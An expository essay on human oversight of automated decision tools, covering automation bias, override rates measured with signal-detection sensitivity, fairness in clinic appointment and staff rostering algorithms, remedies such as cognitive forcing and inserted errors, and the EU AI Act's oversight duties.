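Cummings and Mitchell (2007), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied plans that kept changing. Each of their 12 participants supervised four simulated drones that had to strike targets within set times. Three people used each of four aids. The simplest was a table of text, and the second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and recommended moving a target's deadline to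 ease the workload. The fourth didn't make these recommendations, but it armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

In half-hour sessions with seven unexpected events, the aids made no clear difference. With 13 events, people using the aid that made recommendations did significantly worse than every other group, including those who had only the table.

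Each recommendation dealt with only one busy period, so following it could create a new conflict later in the mission. Participants also spent time asking to move deadlines while more urgent work waited. They treated a busy period 15 minutes away as just as certain as one in the next five minutes, although the more distant one had plenty of time to disappear. Cummings and Mitchell blame both the delay requests and the highlighting. Because the same aid introduced both the highlighting and the recommendations, we can't tell from the experiment which did more damage.

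Performance did not fall steadily as automation increased. People whose aid fired the weapons did about as well overall as those with the two simplest aids, and they tended to know more about what was currently happening (p = 0.084). However, Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in this group, because it struck more targets that headquarters had cancelled than the groups with the timeline or the recommendations did.

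The evidence for this is weak. Participants struck only eight wrong targets in the whole experiment, and the differences between aids were not significant. People who had only the table also tended to make more of these mistakes, and they had to fire every weapon themselves. With three people per aid, one careless participant could have produced the pattern.

### Accurate predictions, longer waits

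A schedule can also be bad even when the software predicts well and calculates correctly. Suppose the clinic has three slots left for four patients, so two of them have to share. Two of the four come from the district with poor buses and each have a 30 per cent chance of missing their visit. The other two each have a 20 per cent chance. If patients miss visits independently, the chance that both patients in the shared slot turn up is as follows.

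| Who shares the slot | Chance that both turn up |
|---|---|
| Both patients from the bus district | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| One from the district and one other | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| Both of the others | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |

A tool that minimises waiting will schedule the two district patients together, and tomorrow it will do the same with the next two. Every prediction is right and each choice causes the least waiting overall, but the same group has to wait every time.

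Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, found this problem in data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. State-of-the-art scheduling methods minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. They do this by putting patients who have a high risk of missing their appointments in overbooked slots or the slots right after them. In this clinic's data, that made Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer than other patients.

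The 30 per cent figure comes from applying these methods to one clinic's patients. But the publisher's press release, INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), presents it as a finding about doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities in general. The gap would be smaller in a clinic whose groups miss visits at similar rates, or one that rarely overbooks.

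Samorani and colleagues removed the gap by minimising the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, rather than everyone's waiting time. The resulting schedules cost about the same as before. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, which summarises an earlier version of the work, also reports no significant rise in cost. In the example with four patients, a fairer pairing raises the chance of a clash from 0.49 to 0.56. But a full day has far more possible arrangements, probably including many that cost nearly the same, so a fair one need not cost much more.

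A new schedule can leave some patients worse off even if its total cost is similar. Suppose Black patients wait 13 minutes on average and make up a fifth of the clinic's patients, while everyone else waits 10 minutes. If the clinic equalises the waits without reducing the total, everyone waits 10.6 minutes, which is 36 seconds longer for most patients. Harris, one of the researchers, calls the method a "win-win-win" in the press release. That may be true if the new schedule also saves time elsewhere, but the change would still be worthwhile if it didn't.

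The new method requires data on which group each patient belongs to. Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that ignored race, and none was both efficient and fair. Removing race from the software would therefore not have solved the problem, and could have made it harder to find.

The unfairness may also reinforce itself. Samorani suggests that patients who wait a long time may become less engaged with their care and miss more visits. The tool would then give them higher risk scores and double-book them more often. The scores would stay accurate throughout if they tracked the patients' behaviour.

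### What the receptionist can see

Each version of the clinic's appointment tool would give the receptionist different clues to this kind of unfairness.

| What the tool does | What she sees | What might make her suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights likely no-shows | Names and records | Many addresses from one district |
| Scores each patient | 0.30 beside some names, 0.20 beside others | Very little, since the scores match attendance |
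| Drafts the schedule | A full day without gaps or clashes | The same people sharing slots, if she compares several days |
| Publishes the schedule | A finished schedule and a deadline for a veto | Complaints in the waiting room |

Totals by group would show the unfairness much more clearly than any of these clues. The following figures, also invented, are what the clinic might have after three months.

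| Average over three months | Bus district | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of missed visits | 30 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Actual share of missed visits | 30 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Minutes in the waiting room | 13 | 10 |

The first two rows show that the tool is accurate. Only the last row shows who waits longer because of the overbooking, and the clinic can't fill it in unless someone records when each patient arrives and when the doctor sees them. If the software stores only bookings and attendance, the receptionist can't find this information there, however long they spend checking.

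Even if the receptionist notices, overriding individual bookings may not help much. Suppose she moves two district patients out of a shared slot and asks the tool for a new draft. It will pick the next pair least likely to both turn up, probably two other patients from the same district. She could correct bookings all afternoon and still have the same problem. The tool's goal needs to change, but she may not have access to it or even know what it is.

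### Managers override schedules all the time

People in laboratory studies often accept too much of what a machine proposes, but shop managers seem to change automated staff schedules frequently. C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, an analytics company's summary of a webinar, reports that store managers adjust these schedules 66 per cent of the time. The figure comes from research led by Caleb Kwon, but the summary is a weak source for it because it also says the dataset covers more than a trillion shifts. That number is implausible, since all the shop workers in the United States would need centuries to work that many shifts.

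These changes can be useful. Kwon (2024), *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, includes a chapter on how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and draws up staff schedules. The chapter grew out of a working paper by Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*. A manager may know that one worker is often late, or that two others work badly together, and the tool may have no record of either.

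Research on ordering stock shows more clearly why overrides can help. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied orders for 19,417 product-store combinations at five branches of a supermarket chain, where an automated system recommended what to order and when. Managers consistently moved orders from the busiest days to quieter ones.

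The system's calculations were correct, but they left out the cost of handling goods in the store. The managers seem to have taken that cost into account, along with the extra sales from better-stocked shelves. They were correcting the system's goal, as the clinic would have to do to make its waiting times fair. Their changes were regular enough that the researchers could turn them into a rule. The rule outperformed the managers, spreading the work more evenly with about the same amount of stock, presumably because it applied their reasoning more consistently.

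Other managers override at the wrong times. The abstract of *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk on a field experiment with another automatic ordering system, describes a "compliance trap". Managers departed most from the algorithm's recommendations when it was most precise, and tended to follow it when it was least precise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. They probably trusted themselves on products with steady demand, which are also the easiest for an algorithm to forecast, and relied on the algorithm when demand was erratic. They delayed orders that the algorithm recommended, placed orders that it didn't, and inflated the quantities.

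The override rate is therefore a very poor measure of how well someone detects errors. Suppose three managers each review 100 automated schedules, of which 20 are faulty, and each overrides 66.

| Manager | Faulty schedules overridden (of 20) | Sound schedules overridden (of 80) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders | 19 | 47 | 1.42 |
| Bea | 13 | 53 | −0.03 |
| Carlos | 8 | 58 | −0.85 |

Anders can tell faulty schedules from sound ones, though he also changes many sound ones. Bea is equally likely to change a schedule whether it is faulty or sound. Carlos, like the managers in the compliance trap, is more likely to change a sound schedule than a faulty one. All three override 66 per cent of schedules, so a head office that knew only this rate could not detect these differences.

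The table also rests on the assumptions that an override repairs a faulty schedule and doesn't make a sound one worse. Either may be wrong when the assignments depend on each other. To judge an override, a company has to compare what happened after the change with what would probably have happened without it, but a manager who changes Thursday's roster never sees how Thursday would have gone under the original.

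Managers may also react to where a forecast comes from. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report that performance mattered most to managers, but they reacted more strongly to errors from AI than to errors from traditional models that performed identically. A company that relabelled its old forecasting software as AI might see more overrides after a bad week, even if the errors were no worse and its managers were no better at spotting them.

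It is often unclear who should win such a disagreement. Some Amazon managers bypass the company's staffing algorithms because they think warehouses change too quickly for software to account for every situation, according to *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a Shopifreaks newsletter item that quotes Business Insider's reporting on internal documents. Amazon thinks too much human judgement stops the algorithms from working properly. Both could be right about different warehouses, and counting overrides won't show who is right in a given one.

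### A fair roster for the people on it

A roster can also look efficient because it leaves out the burden on staff. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* reports that many employers use algorithms that frequently alter shifts to match demand, and that better schedules can raise both productivity and profits. Kwon's dissertation includes another study, with Raman, of how inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. A tool that changes shifts to match every forecast may therefore create some of the staffing gaps it was supposed to prevent. The manager would see unreliable employees and might not connect the problem with the roster.

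*Algorithmic Scheduling in Industry* (Unruh, Haid and colleagues, 2022), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, describes prototype software that lets each worker in a warehouse or factory state up to four preferences, such as working alone or in a team. The software then proposes several rosters and shows how many shifts each person would get and how well each roster meets their preferences. A manager chooses one, and workers can give feedback after trying it.

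This gives the manager much more information than a single finished roster would. She can see at once if one person fares badly, which would be hard to work out from a grid of names and shifts. But the brief presents a design and some ethical arguments, and doesn't test whether managers who see these scores choose fairer rosters.

She also couldn't tell from the scores which roster is fair. Unruh and colleagues note that different ways of designing a fair schedule can conflict, and recommend involving workers in setting the rules. They don't treat schedules made without software as a fair standard either, since a manager may favour some people when assigning shifts, and the majority of a team that decides for itself can keep giving the worst shifts to the same colleagues.

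Suppose the software offers a team of four a choice between two rosters, with scores out of 100 for how well each meets their preferences.

| Roster | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person gets the bad shifts | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 75 |
| Everyone shares them | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first roster has the higher average and is hard on Dev, while the second treats everyone equally. The second seems fairer if the manager considers only this week. But if the team takes turns working the bad shifts, each person averages 75 over four weeks, which is more than they would get with equal shares every week. A manager who checked each week's roster separately would judge all four unfair.

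## What helps people detect more?

Managers who override two thirds of their schedules may be catching faults or changing schedules almost at random. So a remedy that makes people reject more outputs doesn't necessarily make them better at detecting faults. In the earlier clinic example, the receptionist caught 12 of the 20 faults in 1,000 outputs and raised 98 false alarms. If training leads her to catch 16 faults but also raises her false alarms to about 240, she has only become more suspicious, and her sensitivity (d′) is still 1.53. If she catches 16 and her false alarms stay at 98, her d′ rises to about 2.1 because she has become better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

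Many experiments on remedies mainly report how often people followed wrong advice. That number falls with either kind of improvement, so it can't show which one a remedy produced.

### Leaving the choice to the operator

One remedy is to automate less. If the software only gathers and analyses information, the operator still has to decide what to do, which gives her another chance to notice that something is wrong. Crocoll and Coury (*Status or Recommendation*, 1990) tested this idea in a simulated air-defence task. When the aid was reliable, people did about as well whether it described an aircraft or recommended what to do about it, but when it was wrong, they did worse with the recommendation.

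The pilots with the ice aid showed the same pattern, but the Berlin students did not. Little evidence supports the 2014 meta-analysis's boundary between analysis and action selection. In the Australian air traffic experiment, people missed far more when a simple highlighting aid failed. A clinic that replaces draft schedules with highlights may therefore have fewer commission errors but more omission errors.

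This remedy also takes time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who got help exploring the evidence, rather than a recommendation, took about 20 seconds longer per decision. At 40 bookings a day, that would add about 13 minutes.

Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, keeps the advice but makes people think before they can accept it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They also liked the designs less, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking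 benefited more than others, so the same design may do little for someone who just wants to finish the task.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether deciding before seeing an AI's advice helps people recognise bad advice or just makes them stick to their own answer. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore seems to have made them readier to reject advice, not better at judging it. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

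In the 100 typical cases based on Berger and colleagues' data, people who had already formed an answer gave up a correct one in only about 3 cases, but kept a wrong one in 14 where the AI would have corrected them. Deciding first is therefore most useful when the operator does the task well without the AI and the AI's errors are serious.

To decide before seeing the tool's schedule, the receptionist would have to draw up the whole day by hand. The clinic could instead hide the tool's proposal for two of the 40 bookings each day and let her place those patients herself. This would keep her in practice and give the clinic a small sample of judgements that the tool had not influenced.

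### Practising on errors

People check an automated aid's output more thoroughly when they have seen the aid fail than when they have only been told it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people on the Berlin life-support simulator. Some were only told that the diagnostic aid might make mistakes, while others encountered wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of it.

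Because the experiment had so few people, it is more informative about checking than about catching errors. The Berlin group's later experiment provides better evidence about catching errors. Students who had already seen the aid fail accepted fewer wrong diagnoses afterwards (2 of 44, compared with 9 of 44). An exact test on these counts gives a p value of about 0.05, so the benefit is likely but its size is uncertain.

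This remedy probably improves sensitivity, at least in the simulator, because people who read the gauges properly can tell whether a diagnosis is right, so they can reject wrong diagnoses without also rejecting right ones. It should help less with a risk score that nobody can verify at the time.

The kind of error used in practice also matters, because people adapt to the mistakes they have seen, as the drone experiment on misses and false alarms showed. A receptionist who practises only on patients the tool wrongly highlighted may learn to ignore highlights, when the clinic needed her to check the names it didn't highlight. It is also unclear how long the effect of practice lasts. The students' extra checking lasted through a two-hour session, but a clinic would need it to last for months.

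One way to keep people in practice is to insert known errors into their normal work. Airport security services do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then shows screeners whether they caught them. The method addresses a general problem, which is that people miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools among other objects missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

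In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced the errors people make when targets are rare to a shift in their response criterion. People could still tell targets from other objects as well as before, but they needed more evidence to report one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but after short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback, people kept a better criterion even when targets were rare again.

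Inserted errors may therefore make people more willing to object without making them better at telling faulty outputs from correct ones. Suppose the clinic adds 40 faulty bookings to the 1,000 real ones, so that 60 of the 1,040 are faulty. If the receptionist adopts the best criterion for the new frequency, as calculated by the formula, she will catch about 17 of the 20 real faults instead of 12. But her false alarms will rise from 98 to about 280, which is more than 35 extra false alarms for every extra fault caught. That is too many if her old criterion was right for the real frequency of faults. But if months of seeing few faults had made her too reluctant to object, the inserted errors would move her criterion in the right direction.

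Inserted errors also let the clinic measure how many errors she detects, because it knows where it put them. It can't count real faults that nobody notices. If she finds 30 of 50 inserted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 46 and 72 per cent. The estimate holds for real faults only if the inserted ones are equally hard to spot. The clinic also has to remove every inserted error before the schedule goes out, or a test will make a patient miss an appointment.

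### Accountability for accuracy

People may also check more if they expect to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students in a flight simulation that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors. The result is encouraging because little else had worked in this kind of simulation, including adding a co-pilot and telling people to verify. The gauges were always right, so students who checked them could tell good automated instructions from bad ones and not just become more suspicious.

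Accountability worked less well for professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots and found that making them accountable had no clear effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. Professional pilots are already responsible for their passengers' safety, so an experimenter can't add much accountability.

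How carefully people check automated outputs depends partly on what their employer holds them accountable for. A clinic that measures how quickly the receptionist approves schedules gives her a reason to skip checks. A clinic that investigates every override but never an approval also discourages checking, because following the tool becomes the safe choice for her. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Reviewing a random sample of both approvals and overrides would avoid this, although it would take staff time.

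### Do explanations help?

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help operators see when a machine's reasoning has gone wrong. Daish and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people accepted an AI's advice more often when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. In Benk and Miller's experiment, explanations shifted people's criterion but did not improve their d′. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

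Explanations may help more when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Over-reliance on the AI depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on the reward for getting the answer right. People have little reason to read an explanation that takes as much work as solving the maze, but they may use one that lets them verify a hard answer quickly.

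"High risk because of past behaviour" sounds reasonable to the receptionist whether or not Mr Adler plans to come. She can see the mistake if the line is "Missed two visits in 2024; confirmed by phone yesterday", though she may still read it without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did with their gauges.

The EDPS recommends that systems also show how confident they are in each output. This could direct operators' attention to doubtful cases, but in the signal detection experiments with an aid that displayed its certainty, people still made poor use of its judgements. A wrong output shown with high confidence would also look safe to the operator.

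Showing more information on the screen may increase people's workload. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a simulation that combined tracking, monitoring, radio and fuel tasks. Automation took over some of these tasks when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded. In half of the ten-minute sessions, a panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in. In the other half, the aviators saw only the switches. The researchers report that the panel raised a composite measure of workload (p = 0.002), and recommend hiding it by default.

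This finding is less certain than it looks. The aviators did not rate their workload as higher with the panel. Only two of the ten separate measures, how efficiently people combined the tasks and how well they monitored, differed significantly with and without the panel. The researchers say that both got worse with the panel, but the printed averages show the opposite. The efficiency score was 0.76 to 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 to 0.64 without it. Unless the printed scores have the wrong sign, the panel seems to have helped.

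Vogl and colleagues also varied who decided when the automation took over. Aviators who had to approve each handover scored 0.82 to 0.85 on questions about what was going on, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 when the system switched by itself. One of the questions was which tasks the automation had recently done, and people who approved the handover are more likely to know that. Still, losing track of what the automation is doing is a real problem, and asking for consent seems to reduce it. The experiment did not measure whether either design helped people catch the automation's errors.

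### Making unfairness visible

Explanations can also cover an AI's fairness. In Daish and colleagues' parole experiment, 48 non-experts in the United States decided whether to release prisoners. Half were Black and half were White, with equal numbers of men and women. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group it was biased against, and which facts about the prisoners contributed to the bias.

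The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. The AI was right exactly half the time and treated Black and White prisoners equally, while a random-number generator produced the bias figures. The researchers measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between the two groups, regardless of which group the gap favoured.

| Average per person | Alone | With AI | With AI and fairness chart |
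|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy, per cent | 60.2 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Accuracy gap between ethnic groups, points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, points | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The gap fell sharply, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. But the number of decisions also doubled at each step. Someone who judges eight prisoners sees only four from each group, so if they get three right in one group and two in the other, the gap is 25 percentage points. The fourth row gives the average gap for people who are right 60 per cent of the time and treat both groups identically. Chance alone would therefore produce a fall of about the size the researchers observed. They had judged from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions wouldn't distort the results,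 but this calculation suggests they did.

The experiment also found that people's decisions to refuse parole were right more often with the chart. Of the prisoners they refused, 63 per cent went on to reoffend, compared with 45 per cent when people decided alone. The 45 per cent figure is odd because half of the prisoners reoffended, so people who were right about 60 per cent of the time overall should have been right about more than half of their refusals. People who refused hardly anyone in their eight decisions may have distorted the average.

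We calculate from the published averages that, without the chart, people rejected about 51 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 32 per cent of the right ones. With it, they rejected 53 and 34 per cent. Their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 0.5 in both cases, so the chart did not make them noticeably better at recognising inaccurate advice. With the chart, people also found the system harder to use, and only about 60 per cent of their answers about which group the bias harmed were correct. The bias shown in the chart was unrelated to the advice people got, so we still don't know whether such a chart helps people spot unfair advice.

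Wilson and colleagues had people take an implicit-association test before choosing candidates, but this provides no better evidence of resistance to biased advice. Training is more promising. In Jakob and colleagues' studies of pay decisions, people who had practised a clear rule until they applied it reliably could then identify most of the decisions that broke it. An employer can use this method when it has a written standard that applies to individual cases.

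A report of outcomes by group, such as the clinic's table of waiting times, should raise people's sensitivity (d′) to group differences the most, because they can count cases instead of relying on memory. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of cases, so four similar clinics that pooled their records could double their d′, or reach the same d′ as one clinic in a quarter of the time.

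Such reports also produce false alarms. If the tool treats everyone alike and the clinic tests one difference every month at the usual 5 per cent level, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A clinic that compares twenty groups should expect about one false alarm every month. The clinic should therefore look at how large a difference is and whether it persists. It also has to collect the data, which may include sensitive facts such as ethnicity. I know of no experiment that has tested whether operators who get these reports change unfair schedules more often.

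### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

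These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the delay in technical standards as one reason. Only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it covers how providers manage quality.

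Tools that allocate work can fall under these rules. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A roster tool that gives fewer shifts to workers it scores as unreliable fits this description well, while one that only matches staff numbers to opening hours fits less obviously. In May 2026 the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, reads the draft as presuming that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk.

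The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *EU AI Act* that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, so an employer can't escape the rules just by having a manager approve each roster. The clinic's appointment tool schedules patients, not workers, so the employment category would not cover it. Another category might, depending on details such as whether the tool also ranks emergency patients.

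The evidence partly supports the duty, because awareness helps somewhat. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, training about omission and commission errors was the only measure that reduced how many wrong instructions students followed. But the trained students still followed 43 per cent of them, and the training did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce. Flawed recommendations also misled many of the doctors in Pakistan, despite their training on AI.

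Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the wrong party. The duty falls on the provider, but over-reliance happens in the deployer's organisation and depends partly on workload, motivation and management, which the provider doesn't control. A software company can add a warning to its manual, for example, but it can't give a receptionist time to read the schedule. Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring only awareness of it. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, which seems sensible while most of the standards are still unfinished.

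Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in a legal article that shares the title *Better together?* with the child protection study, add that the Act does not specify how long human oversight should last, and that explanations can themselves increase over-reliance. They conclude that the Act only partly makes human oversight a means of achieving fairness.

The EDPS paper lists assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be false, such as that operators have real authority or that a decision isn't automated if a person signs it off. Its example of missing authority is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used for school grades in 2020, which lowered about 40 per cent of the grades teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so better error detection would have made no difference. The EDPS suggests that organisations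 whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

### Can oversight be designed and tested?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that requiring human review can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each decision, and the official may then take the blame for faults she had little chance of catching. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

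The argument is stronger as a case against untested oversight than as a reason to give up on human review, because people do sometimes catch errors. The endoscopists who weighed their own certainty against the AI's did better than either they or the AI did alone. Sterz and colleagues, who discuss Green's criticism, call the overall evidence mixed and describe designs that have worked.

In one design, the machine produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used automatically. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, which made decisions more accurate in some tasks. But if the set contains the right answer 95 per cent of the time, the person cannot choose it in the other 5 per cent, and nobody reviews the cases in which the set contains only one answer and it is wrong.

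*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers the fullest reply to the critics. Laux co-wrote it, as did Onnasch, who led the 2014 meta-analysis. It treats oversight as something an organisation has to design, staff and evaluate by how much harm it prevents. It also distinguishes three aims that need different tests: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and having a person and machine achieve better results together than either could alone. It includes a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two official overseers might each leave problems to the other. This was useful to find, but the exercise tested whether people could use the template, not whether they would catch more errors.

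Good design also has to give people a feasible job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. Some also preferred to check answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is good for morale but may miss errors in the other answers.

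The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, calls for randomised trials of human oversight in every high-risk use. It argues that nobody should use a system in its tested form if people can't prevent the biases that the trial reveals. Such trials are feasible. A group of clinics would need about 150 faulty bookings in each half of the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a new screen raises receptionists' detection rate from 60 to 75 per cent. They would need somewhat more because each receptionist would judge many of the bookings. At a fault rate of 2 per cent and 40 bookings a day, one clinic would take nearly 190 working days to collect 150 real faults. Several clinics could finish in a few weeks if they inserted errors.

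The trial would have to run during normal opening hours and count false alarms as well as correct detections. To test whether people detect unfairness to groups, it would have to track whole schedules over time.
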